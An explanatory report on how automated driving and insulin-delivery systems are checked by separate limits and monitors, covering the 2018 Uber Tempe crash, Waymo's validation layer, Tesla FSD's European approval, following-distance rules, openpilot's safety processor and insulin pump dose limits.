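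During the one-second suppression, the car slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph because it was approaching a planned right turn. At the average of those speeds, it travelled about 61 feet (19 metres). It was roughly 73 feet from Herzberg when the suppression began, so it was about 12 feet from her when the alert sounded. It hit her at 39 mph.

The filter delayed emergency braking for one second because a false alarm would often disappear in that time as new sensor readings came in, while a real hazard would still be there. During that second, the filter blocked all emergency braking, including any that was needed, so its false-block rate was 100%. The safety driver was the fallback, but the software did not alert her when suppression began.

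Uber told the NTSB that it added the filter because it was concerned that false alarms would cause the car to make extreme manoeuvres needlessly. The concern was reasonable because a car that brakes hard for no visible reason may be hit from behind. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The causes aren't in the records, and some of the drivers who hit the test cars may have been careless.

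A recall by Zoox, Amazon's self-driving unit, provides more direct evidence. In 2025, Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles because they could brake hard unexpectedly, for instance when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind, according to the US road safety regulator's recall notice (NHTSA, 2025). Claims Journal (2025) reported that two motorcyclists had been injured in rear-end collisions after such braking.

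### Would immediate braking have saved her?

Removing the delay alone would probably have changed little. The software had already calculated that it couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it would still only have sounded the alert and begun the gentle slowdown, but 1.2 seconds before impact instead of 0.2.

Even if Uber had also let the software brake to reduce the severity of a collision, the 5 m/s³ limit on how fast braking could increase would still have been a problem. At that rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build from zero to 7 m/s², longer than the car had left. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 33 mph. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph, a speed at which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive. The car could brake harder than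 the software allowed. Police tests at the site measured an average of 0.92 g, enough to stop from 43.2 mph in about 68 feet if the brakes reached full force at once. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably have struck her at low speed or narrowly missed her.

Direct execution would therefore have helped Herzberg only if Uber had also relaxed its other restrictions on braking. It would also have acted on every false alarm on earlier trips. Uber's design had some logic, since an attentive driver can brake when the software fails to, but can't undo a needless stop in time to prevent a rear-end collision.

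In an invented case, the software calls for emergency braking 1,000 times, and ten of the hazards are real. Acting on every call produces 990 needless hard stops. If one in 200 of those leads to a rear-end collision that injures someone, about five people are hurt. The filter prevents most of these injuries but delays braking in the ten real emergencies. The delay does no harm if the safety driver always takes over in time, but if she is looking away a third of the time, about three emergencies go unanswered, and any of them could be fatal. The NTSB's report gives no false-alarm rate, so this comparison can't be made with Uber's figures, but the example shows that the harm from the filter depended heavily on the driver's attention.

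Instead of waiting to confirm a hazard, Uber's system could also have used a second detector with its own sensors to confirm it sooner, and the Volvo already had one.

### Two controllers and one brake

Volvo's system, City Safety, used radar and a camera to detect vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. It warned the driver of a likely collision and braked if the driver didn't respond. It switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving, an arrangement Volvo had made possible.

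Fortune (2018) reported from the NTSB's preliminary findings that Uber's reason was to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The final report gives two more specific reasons. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for choosing between braking commands if both systems sent one.

After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did not respond, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

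These results come from the system's manufacturer and assume that its sensors worked perfectly. Volvo also stated that the system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when braking would have begun. Physical tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, give the results some independent support. Thatcham recreated the crash with the same model of car and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded only that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe.

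The conflict Uber wanted to avoid could have arisen in this crash. Uber's software planned a swerve to the right 1.5 seconds before impact, and Volvo's system would have started braking a tenth of a second later. Hard braking can interfere with a swerve because slowing and turning both use the tyres' limited grip. Braking was the better choice in this case, but the brake module had no way to determine that.

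A simple rule would be to apply the stronger of the two systems' braking commands. Neither system could then cancel the other's emergency stop, but the car would brake for both systems' false alarms and could still brake in the middle of a swerve. Giving Uber's software permanent priority would protect its manoeuvres but make Volvo's system useless when Uber's software was wrong. A third option is to decide according to the situation, which requires something like the decision module in Sha's Simplex architecture, and engineers then have to make sure that this module chooses correctly.

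Uber and Volvo took the third option after the crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, which system gets priority depends on the circumstances. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency. It had made both changes by the time testing resumed nine months after the crash, so the conflict was solvable. Disabling Volvo's system had spared Uber that work but removed a detector that didn't share the errors of Uber's software.

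### The safety driver as the last check

With Volvo's system off and Uber's emergency braking restricted, the car depended on its safety driver. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Streaming records show that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed that, while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but its log showed no activity.

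The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash. It named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, supervision and precautions against inattention as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

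Visual Expert, a site on human factors in accidents, objects that the NTSB's list of contributing factors omits the driving system itself, including its failure to identify Herzberg and the deliberate one-second wait. The NTSB criticises both the classification failures and the braking rules elsewhere in its findings, but the objection is partly fair, because someone who reads only the statement of probable cause would learn about the driver's phone and not about the filter.

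Uber had good reason to expect inattention. Research that the NTSB cites found that people are poor at monitoring automation and detect its failures less reliably when failures are rare, so drivers become worse at catching failures as the driving system improves. Yet about five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one, leaving the driver to record unusual events on the tablet as well as watch the road. Uber had cameras facing its drivers but rarely reviewed the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it did find 18 drivers breaking its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the driver in the Tempe crash.

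The same weakness has since appeared in cars sold to the public. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* examines two crashes in which Ford cars using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. In March 2026 the NTSB announced that overreliance on the automation had contributed to both. It also recommended federal guidelines on how such systems should work alongside automatic emergency braking. Drivers could turn off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, although Ford told ArcaMax that this wasn't found to be a factor in either crash, and newer versions require it to be on.

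### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. It had shortened the suppression period in stages, testing the effect, before removing it. The software could now brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It also kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked early enough to avoid her.

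Uber also put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. These changes made the human check less dependent on one person's attention, but the driver still had to look up and react in time.

The company told the NTSB that removing the filter had not increased needless hard braking. But by then its cars were driving a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with better software for recognising objects. Braking at 0.71 g stops a car in about 29 feet from 25 mph, compared with 87 feet from 43.2 mph, so the software could wait much longer for clear evidence before it had to brake hard. The results from that loop are therefore weak evidence of how often the March 2018 software would have braked needlessly at 45 mph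 without the filter.

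## Waymo and Tesla: does a learned driver need a separate check?

Uber's 2018 software used separately designed stages to classify objects, predict their paths and plan a response. Newer systems give most of this work to large neural networks that learn from recorded driving. In the purest form of end-to-end driving, one network takes in camera images and outputs steering and speed commands. Nobody can list the rules such a network follows, so companies disagree about whether other software should test its output before the car acts on it. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, checks every planned path with a separate validation layer. Tesla, which sells a system that a driver must supervise, has argued to European regulators that fixed limits would stop its network from driving safely.

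Human drivers set a high standard for either design. In *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, published in Scientific American, transport engineer Steven Shladover calculated that US traffic has one fatal crash in about 3.6 million hours of driving and one injury crash in about 61,000 hours. Few complex software systems run that long without a serious failure. In early 2024, Shladover concluded that driving software can't depend entirely on machine learning and also needs explicit guardrails.

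### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) divides the driving model into three parts. The first combines camera, lidar and radar readings to quickly work out what is around the car and where. The second is a vision-language model, which uses general knowledge to interpret images and handles rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, this model can prompt the car to turn around even though the lanes may be physically clear. The third part uses the output of the other two to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories (planned paths for the car). A separate onboard layer then verifies those trajectories.

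Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, adds that the layer tests every trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo describes the layer as independent and AI-based, and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI among its techniques.

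Some of these tests need no AI. To check whether the car plans to take a bend too fast for its tyres, software squares the speed, divides by the radius of the bend and compares the result with a limit. Testing for a collision is harder because it requires predicting where a cyclist will be in three seconds, and testing for a red light requires recognising the light. Waymo probably uses learned methods for tests like these, although it doesn't say which ones are learned and which are fixed. The layer checks every trajectory, so it meets Anderson's requirement that a monitor must always be invoked, but its learned parts can't meet his requirement for verification.

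How independent the layer is depends on where it gets its information. In the December post, Waymo writes that the part of the model that generates trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals, an error in the model could produce a dangerous path along with signals that wrongly indicate it is safe. The layer may also have its own way of detecting objects, but neither post describes one.

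To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 miles. In nine cases out of ten, it detects every object but plans badly, and the checking layer misses only 1% of these errors. In the tenth case, the model fails to detect an object, and the layer misses 90% of these errors because it depends on the same detection. The overall miss rate is then about 10%, so a dangerous path gets through roughly once in 100,000 miles, compared with once in a million if the layer missed only 1% of both kinds of error.

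Waymo also doesn't explain what the car does when a path is rejected. It could take the model's next-best path, as the cooling controller takes the next-best setting, or switch to a simpler fallback that brings it to a stop. Stopping is safe in a quiet street but may not be on a motorway.

### What Waymo's crash record can't show

By December 2025, Waymo had driven well over 100 million miles without a driver and reported less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have had. That is strong evidence for the system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes, because the cars also use lidar, detailed maps and a heavily tested driving model, and operate only in selected cities.

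Neither post gives the rate at which the layer rejects paths, which could be once a mile or once a year. A count of rejections per million miles would help, but Waymo would also have to report how many of the rejected paths were dangerous. It could estimate this by replaying each rejected path in its simulator, where other traffic reacts to the car, and recording how often the path ends in a collision. The same replays would give the false-block rate. To find the miss rate, Waymo would need to count the actual crashes and near misses that followed a path the layer had approved.

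Waymo's claim that it needs the layer is similarly hard to assess. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads its onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* gives no figures to support this. It also notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour Waymo, which has years of testing, over newer rivals. Waymo may well be right, since it has tried both approaches and would have reason to drop the layer if it added cost without benefit.

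### School buses, gates and a child in the road

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation that October, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around the front of a bus. Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that its flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible from the car's position. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about twenty illegal passes, and violations continued after a software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles in December. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation in January 2026.

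A layer that tests paths against traffic law should stop a car from passing a school bus illegally. The layer may have lacked an adequate rule for school buses at the time, or it may have had the rule but wrong information about the bus. Waymo's account of the Atlanta case suggests the second explanation for that case. A rule about flashing lights doesn't help if the car can't detect them, and a second component using the same sensors can't detect them either. A more cautious rule could require the car to wait behind any stopped school bus unless it detects that the lights are off, but cars would then sometimes wait behind parked buses unnecessarily.

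An earlier Waymo recall, in May 2025, covered about 1,200 vehicles after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Here too, a collision check works only if the car has recognised the obstacle.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and NHTSA opened an investigation into whether it had been driving cautiously enough. Fixed limits are little help in judging caution, because the right speed depends on what might be hidden behind the parked vehicle. A learned judge might do better, which is one argument for an AI-based layer.

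### Tesla's case against fixed limits

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, uses eight cameras and a neural network to steer, brake, change lanes and make turns while a driver watches. To sell it in Europe, Tesla needed exemptions from UN Regulation 171, which sets rules for systems that help a driver with steering and speed. heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* explains the legal route, Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval rules, which lets a member state make an exception for technology the common rules don't yet cover.

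In its safety file, *Article 39*, Tesla gives three reasons why FSD doesn't fit the regulation. The network finds a path by "continuous probabilistic optimization", which Tesla considers incompatible with deterministic rules. The regulation's limits on steering and speed prevent safe actions that the network has learned from human drivers. Restrictions on when and how the system can operate also make it less comfortable, so fewer people will use a system that Tesla believes prevents crashes.

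The first reason is the weakest. A path has a definite speed and curvature at every point, no matter how the network produced it, and a few lines of code can compare those values with set limits. Waymo also generates its paths with a learned model, and it checks every one.

The second reason is stronger. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h has to move two metres sideways to miss a pedestrian, accelerating sideways for the first half of the manoeuvre and decelerating at the same rate for the second. With sideways acceleration limited to 3 m/s², it needs about 1.6 seconds and 23 metres of road. At 5 m/s², it needs 1.3 seconds and 18 metres. If the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, only the car that can reach 5 m/s² can steer clear in time. However, the regulation sets such limits because a sudden, mistaken swerve gives the supervising driver little time to correct it.

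Tesla asked for five exemptions:

| What FSD would be allowed to do | Tesla's main evidence |
|---|---|
| Start manoeuvres itself on motorways and omit prompts to hold the wheel, as long as it can monitor the driver visually | 99% fewer minor collisions during lane changes |
| Do the same on other roads | 95% fewer minor collisions during lane changes |
| Start manoeuvres even if it has detected inattention or is warning the driver | A warning came shortly before 2.5% of 513 million lane changes |
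| Exceed the limit on sideways acceleration | 55% to 75% fewer events of 3 m/s² or more |
| Exceed the detected speed limit to suit the traffic | No faster than the median of nearby traffic in 98% of cases |

Tesla compares collisions and sideways acceleration under FSD with those of people driving Teslas that have automatic emergency braking and other active safety features. It reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD, depending on the type of road. It acknowledges that these figures don't account for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers choose when to turn FSD on, and if they prefer to drive themselves in heavy snow or through roadworks, FSD's record will look better for that reason alone. Tesla separates the results by type of road, which removes part of the problem, and describes them as associations rather than proof of cause.

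### Evidence on cornering and speed

Tesla counted events in which sideways acceleration reached 3 m/s² or more. On North American roads other than motorways, FSD had 365 per 1,000 miles and human drivers had 816. In Europe, Tesla's trained test drivers using FSD had 304, compared with 1,087 for ordinary customers driving themselves. FSD seems to corner more gently than people, although the European comparison also reflects the difference between test drivers and customers.

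This doesn't show that FSD needs the exemption. To support the claim that a limit prevents safe manoeuvres, Tesla would need cases where the car avoided a collision by exceeding it, or a comparison of the same software with and without the limit. The 365 events per 1,000 miles amount to one every 2.7 miles, although Tesla says FSD rarely exceeds the threshold. A strict limit at 3 m/s² would therefore affect ordinary town driving as well as emergencies. Most of those events presumably happen on bends, since a car on a curve with a radius of 20 metres reaches 3 m/s² at about 28 km/h. Slowing down a little for bends would add only seconds. A designer could keep a low limit for ordinary bends and a higher one for avoiding a collision, if the software can reliably tell the two situations apart.

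The speed evidence is thinner. Tesla took 708 random samples of FSD driving its European test cars faster than the limit it had detected, then dropped those at low speed. In 668 of the remaining 680, the car was at or below the median speed of nearby traffic going the same way. In the other 12, it was slightly above the median but no faster than the fastest vehicle. Tesla argues that the feature corrects for speed limits the car has misread, for instance when it mistakes a side road's limit for the main road's.

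Tesla selected only cases with another vehicle nearby, so the study doesn't cover empty roads, where traffic can't justify the car's speed. Tesla also compared FSD's speed with that of other drivers rather than the legal limit, so a car that keeps up with speeding traffic passes the test. Keeping up may be safer on a motorway, but it wouldn't be on a street with children.

### The driver is still a check

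A driver can override FSD at any moment, so it is not an example of direct execution. Tesla lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for the low collision rates, so those rates measure the car and driver together.

Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities show roughly how much the safety driver contributes. The cars passed through about 233,000 predefined situations, such as crossings and roundabouts, and a situation counted as a failure if the safety driver had to intervene to keep the car safe or legal. The failure rate was about 1% overall, 2.5% for traffic lights and 7% for stop signs. Tesla chose difficult routes, with hundreds of situations each, and failures averaged about three per hour of driving (one intervention at a junction may count as several failures). Tesla recorded no safety-critical events, but a trained driver stepped in every time the software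 failed.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into similar errors on American roads. It covers about 2.9 million Teslas and followed reports that cars using FSD had run red lights or driven into oncoming lanes. The agency is also examining crashes in poor visibility.

Ordinary owners are less reliable than test drivers. Tesla's cars monitor the driver with a cabin camera, give escalating warnings and eventually slow to a stop if the driver doesn't respond. The third exemption weakens the connection between this monitoring and the car's actions, because the car may start a lane change that the driver's distraction would otherwise have prevented. Tesla argues that drivers are attentive because 2.5% of lane changes involved a recent warning, but that is about 13 million lane changes. Tesla also reports 67% fewer signs of fatigue among motorway drivers using FSD, although a monitoring system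 that overlooks tired drivers would produce the same result.

Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reported that a US congressman had asked NHTSA whether Tesla's monitoring works. The number of sleeping drivers is hard to interpret without the number of cars on the road, but each case is a monitoring failure if FSD was driving at the time. Tesla has relaxed its reminders to American drivers, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, and Elon Musk has said that the system would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, though texting at the wheel is illegal in 49 states.

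The cars have an automatic check as well. Emergency braking remains available while FSD is driving, and Tesla counted 67,434 activations in about 1.9 billion North American miles in 2025, or one in roughly 28,000 miles. Waymo's posts lack this kind of figure. Tesla's figure is still hard to interpret, because the company doesn't say how many activations were necessary. The rate is 73% to 84% lower than for human drivers, which Tesla treats as a sign of fewer near misses. But if emergency braking depends on the same cameras as FSD, it will also stay inactive when both miss a hazard. On small local roads in Europe, the rate with FSD was no lower than for human drivers, though that result rests on only 37 activations.

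### What the regulators decided

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026 after more than 18 months of testing. It stressed that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. It also said that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable, which weakens any argument based on the nearly two billion miles Tesla has logged in America.

*Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June by the Dutch authority RDW, reports that RDW staff carried out more than 1,000 test runs of their own and compared European test cars using FSD with recent Teslas without it. By then, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with no "relevant incidents". At an average of 50 km/h, that is 480,000 hours. Using Shladover's American rates as a rough guide, we would expect about eight injury crashes in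 that time and probably no fatal ones. The record is therefore encouraging about injuries, if RDW counts them as relevant incidents, but uninformative about deaths. In April RDW had called FSD safer than other assistance systems, but in June it wrote that FSD was "at least as safe as" them.

Other countries had doubts, many of them about the exemptions. Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa* reports that a Swedish official was surprised that FSD could exceed the speed limit, and that a Finnish one asked whether Tesla really meant to allow hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. But a Danish official thought FSD had performed very well in Copenhagen's rush hour. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objected to hands-off driving and to manoeuvres that the car starts itself.

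Tesla then accepted a fixed limit on how far drivers could let the car exceed the speed limit. On 3 November, RDW approved a maximum of 10%, down from 50%, which lowered the highest speed on a 100 km/h road from 150 to 110 km/h. The margin also returns to zero each time the car starts. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that Germany had secured the 10% cap before agreeing to support approval across the EU. RDW tested the changed system and found no harmful effect on how the car drove, so a learned driver and a deterministic rule were compatible, at least for speed.

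Later that month, RDW approved further restrictions. Drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. They get earlier warnings if they look away and a full violation if they are distracted during a manoeuvre. If the car proposes a higher maximum speed, the driver must confirm it by scrolling a wheel before it takes effect. UA.News reports that ten other countries, including Finland, have recognised the Dutch approval. EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date.

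### Tesla without a driver

Tesla also launched a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. In January 2026 it began offering some rides with no employee in the car. Evidence from supervised driving doesn't carry over to these rides, because nobody is at the wheel to correct the errors that drivers correct elsewhere. A 1% failure rate at difficult junctions may be acceptable with an alert driver but would be disastrous without one.

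The taxis may run better software than the 2025 test cars did, and they can stay on streets that Tesla knows well. To judge their safety, we would need the number of crashes per mile without a supervisor and an account of what now catches errors in the driver's place. Tesla's European file contains neither, since it covers only the supervised product. Waymo argues that a company can't reach full autonomy by gradually improving a driver-assistance system, because human supervisors correct problems without anyone noticing them. Waymo competes with Tesla, but the problem it describes is real. When a driver intervenes out of mild unease, the records won't show whether that prevented a crash.

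### How different are the two designs?

Waymo's and Tesla's systems differ less than the companies' arguments suggest, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's model learns from data much as Tesla's does, although Tesla's supporters often describe Waymo's software as a pile of handwritten rules. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out that "end-to-end" describes training in which corrections pass back through the whole network, and that a network with several parts can be trained this way. Without the part that combines data from its sensors, Waymo's model would look a lot like Tesla's. Wayve, a British company that also promotes end-to-end driving, includes a "safety expert sub-system" in its own diagram.

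This comparison is mostly about the models that propose a path, and two similar models can have very different checks. But a model's design does affect how it can be checked. Waymo's model produces an explicit list of objects and road features as an intermediate output, which Waymo says makes it possible to validate the model's output while the car is driving. A network that goes straight from images to steering has no such list, so a check on it would have to detect the objects itself. This would take more computing power, but it would also make the check more independent than one that reads the model's own list.

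### A safe following distance

A deterministic check can let the learned driver choose any path that satisfies a few conditions. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published a set of such conditions, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, in 2017. The simplest condition sets the minimum distance to the car in front.

The calculation assumes a bad case. The front car, travelling at speed v_f, suddenly brakes at a rate b_f. The rear car, travelling at v_r, takes a response time ρ to react and accelerates at a rate a for the whole of that time. Then it brakes at a rate b_r until it stops. During the response time, the rear car covers v_r ρ + ½aρ², and its speed rises to v_r + aρ. A car that brakes steadily from a speed v needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. The rear car must have enough room for its response and its braking, less the distance that the front car covers while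 stopping:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_r − v_f²/2b_f

(If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.)

Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s² during the response, and braking of 8 m/s² by the front car. The rear car covers 10.4 metres before it brakes and reaches 21.5 m/s. The front car stops in 25 metres. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 57.8 metres to stop, and the minimum distance is

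10.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres

If the engineer assumes instead that it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs only 38.5 metres to stop, and the minimum distance falls to 24 metres for the same cars on the same road.

| Assumed braking by the rear car | Minimum distance | Time gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 43 m | 2.2 s |
| 6 m/s² | 24 m | 1.2 s |
| 8 m/s² | 14 m | 0.7 s |

With the 43-metre gap that the cautious assumption requires, a lane of five-metre cars can carry about 1,500 cars an hour at this speed, compared with nearly 2,500 with a 24-metre gap. In dense traffic, other drivers will also keep moving into the 43-metre gap, and the car will have to drop back each time. A check with this setting would reject many paths that a good human driver would consider normal.

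The bolder assumption fails on a slippery road. Suppose the rear car follows at 24 metres and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², but the rear car manages only 4 m/s² because its tyres are worn and the road is wet. The rear car hits the stationary front car at about 12 m/s, or 45 km/h, even though the check approved the distance the whole time. Engineers can prove that the formula prevents the collision if its assumptions hold, but they can't use that proof to choose the assumptions.

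The minimum distance also depends on response time. With braking of 6 m/s², increasing the response time from half a second to one second raises the distance from 24 to 41 metres. A company could adjust the values to the weather, but the check would then depend on the car's estimate of how much grip it has. Tesla's objection to fixed limits is most convincing when a single value has to cover every road and every kind of weather. Regulators can answer it by setting limits that vary with conditions, though this makes the check harder to verify.

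### openpilot's safety processor

openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from the American company comma.ai, has a much simpler check. Owners add it to an ordinary car, where an end-to-end model computes how to steer and when to brake. A reader commenting on Understanding AI's article described the separate safety processor, called Panda, which sits between openpilot's computer and the car's internal network and tests the commands that pass through it.

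Panda limits the driving commands, such as how hard the system can brake or how quickly the steering can change, without using any information about the road or the planned path. Suppose the braking limit is 3.5 m/s² and a fault in the model produces a command for 8 m/s² when the motorway ahead is empty. Panda's processor blocks the command, so a driver following behind has more time to react. Every command has to go through this code, which can be short enough for an engineer to read and test in full, so the check comes much closer to Anderson's standard than a learned validation layer can. It also saves money, because only the small processor has to meet the strictest hardware standards and the main computer can be built like a smartphone.

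The limits can miss a dangerous path made up entirely of gentle commands. If the model mistakes a motorway exit for the main lane and the car drifts towards the barrier between them, each steering command may be well within the limits, and the processor will pass them all. The processor will also hold back hard braking that the car needs, as Uber's limits did in Tempe. The limits are meant to keep the car's errors slow enough for a person to correct, so they protect an attentive driver far better than one who has fallen asleep.

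## Insulin pumps and prescription renewals: automatic decisions within medical limits

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, so they have to take it as a drug. Too little raises blood glucose and can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acids in the body, within hours, while too much lowers glucose and may cause confusion, seizures or loss of consciousness. An automated insulin delivery system adjusts the dose every few minutes, even while its user sleeps. Nobody can approve each decision, so its designers rely mainly on fixed limits. Prescription renewals can usually wait for a doctor, and when Utah let an AI system handle them, the state started by having a doctor approve each one.

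### From a glucose reading to a dose

The system consists of a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump and a control program. Control-IQ, a widely used controller from the American company Tandem Diabetes Care, works in a cycle:

1. The sensor sends a glucose reading every five minutes, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The usual goal is to stay between 70 and 180.
2. The program forecasts glucose half an hour ahead from recent readings and the insulin it has already delivered.
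3. It proposes a dose. It raises the background flow of insulin if the forecast is above 160, lowers it below 112.5 and stops it below 70. Above 180, it can add a separate correction dose.
4. Fixed limits reduce the proposal. The program gives only 60% of the correction it calculates, at most once an hour, and a further limit covers all the insulin delivered over two hours.
5. The pump delivers what remains.

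If sensor readings stop for about 20 minutes, the pump returns to a background rate that the user and a clinician set in advance. Stopping the insulin would be dangerous, so the pump, like a cooling plant, needs a fallback that keeps it running.

Users still have to announce meals by entering the carbohydrate they are about to eat, and the pump calculates a dose for them to confirm. Injected insulin takes about 15 minutes to begin working and an hour or more to reach its full effect, while food can raise glucose sooner. A controller that waits for glucose to rise therefore doses late, and a large late dose may still be working after the meal has been absorbed. Users should also announce exercise, which makes insulin act more strongly, because the pump can't take back insulin it has already delivered.

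### Subtracting the insulin that is still working

This delay creates a hazard for any controller that acts repeatedly. Glucose may still be high an hour after a dose, although the insulin already in the body is enough to bring it down. The program therefore subtracts active insulin from each new correction:

dose = (glucose − target) / fall per unit − active insulin

These numbers are an illustration, not dosing advice. If a person's glucose is 250, the target is 110 and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50, the person needs (250 − 110)/50 = 2.8 units. If 2 units from an earlier dose are still active, the program allows 0.8 more.

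Suppose the program doesn't subtract active insulin and calculates a full correction every hour. The same person starts at 250 with no active insulin, and each unit works evenly over four hours.

| Hours | Glucose with subtraction | New dose | Glucose without subtraction | New dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 2.8 | 250 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 215 | 0 | 215 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 180 | 0 | 154 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 145 | 0 | 82 | 0 |
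| 4 | 110 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Each of the three doses in the right-hand column would be reasonable on its own. Together they total 5.8 units, twice what the person needed, and would cause a medical emergency well before the fourth hour. A cap of 3 units per dose would have allowed all three, so the check also has to account for insulin still active from earlier doses.

The subtraction depends on an assumption about how long insulin lasts. If the program is set for three hours and the insulin works for five, it will subtract too little. The subtraction also doesn't protect against a false reading. If the sensor reads 250 when glucose is really 120, and no insulin is active, the formula still gives a dose of 2.8 units. The 60% rule cuts this to about 1.7, which could still lower glucose to about 36 unless the controller detects the fall and reduces the background flow in time.

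### What the trials found

In the main randomized trial of Control-IQ, *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019), Brown and colleagues assigned 112 people aged 14 or over to the automated system and 56 to a pump and sensor without it. The share of time that glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% in the automated group and stayed at 59% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. The automated group also spent less time with low glucose (below 70 mg/dL), by 0.88 percentage points or about 13 minutes a day.

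Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar. One person using the automated system developed ketoacidosis after the tubing set that carries insulin into the body failed. Dose limits can't prevent that because they apply only to the insulin the program orders, which may not all reach the body.

*A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva et al., 2025) tested a later version on 319 people with type 2 diabetes who used insulin. Over 13 weeks, time in range rose from 48% to 64% with automation and from 51% to 52% without it. Low blood sugar was rare in both groups, but one person in the automated group had a severe episode.

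Like Waymo's crash record, these results can't show how much each limit contributed, and a trial without the subtraction would be hard to justify.

### A neural network that imitates the controller

Control-IQ calculates doses with formulas that engineers can read. In *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas*, Kovatchev and colleagues (2024) tested whether a neural network could do the calculation instead. They trained a network to reproduce the output of a University of Virginia algorithm that simulates future glucose and searches for the best dose. Fifteen adults who already used automated insulin delivery then spent two 20-hour sessions in a hotel, one with the network and one with the original algorithm, in random order.

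| | Neural network | Original algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 86% | 87% |
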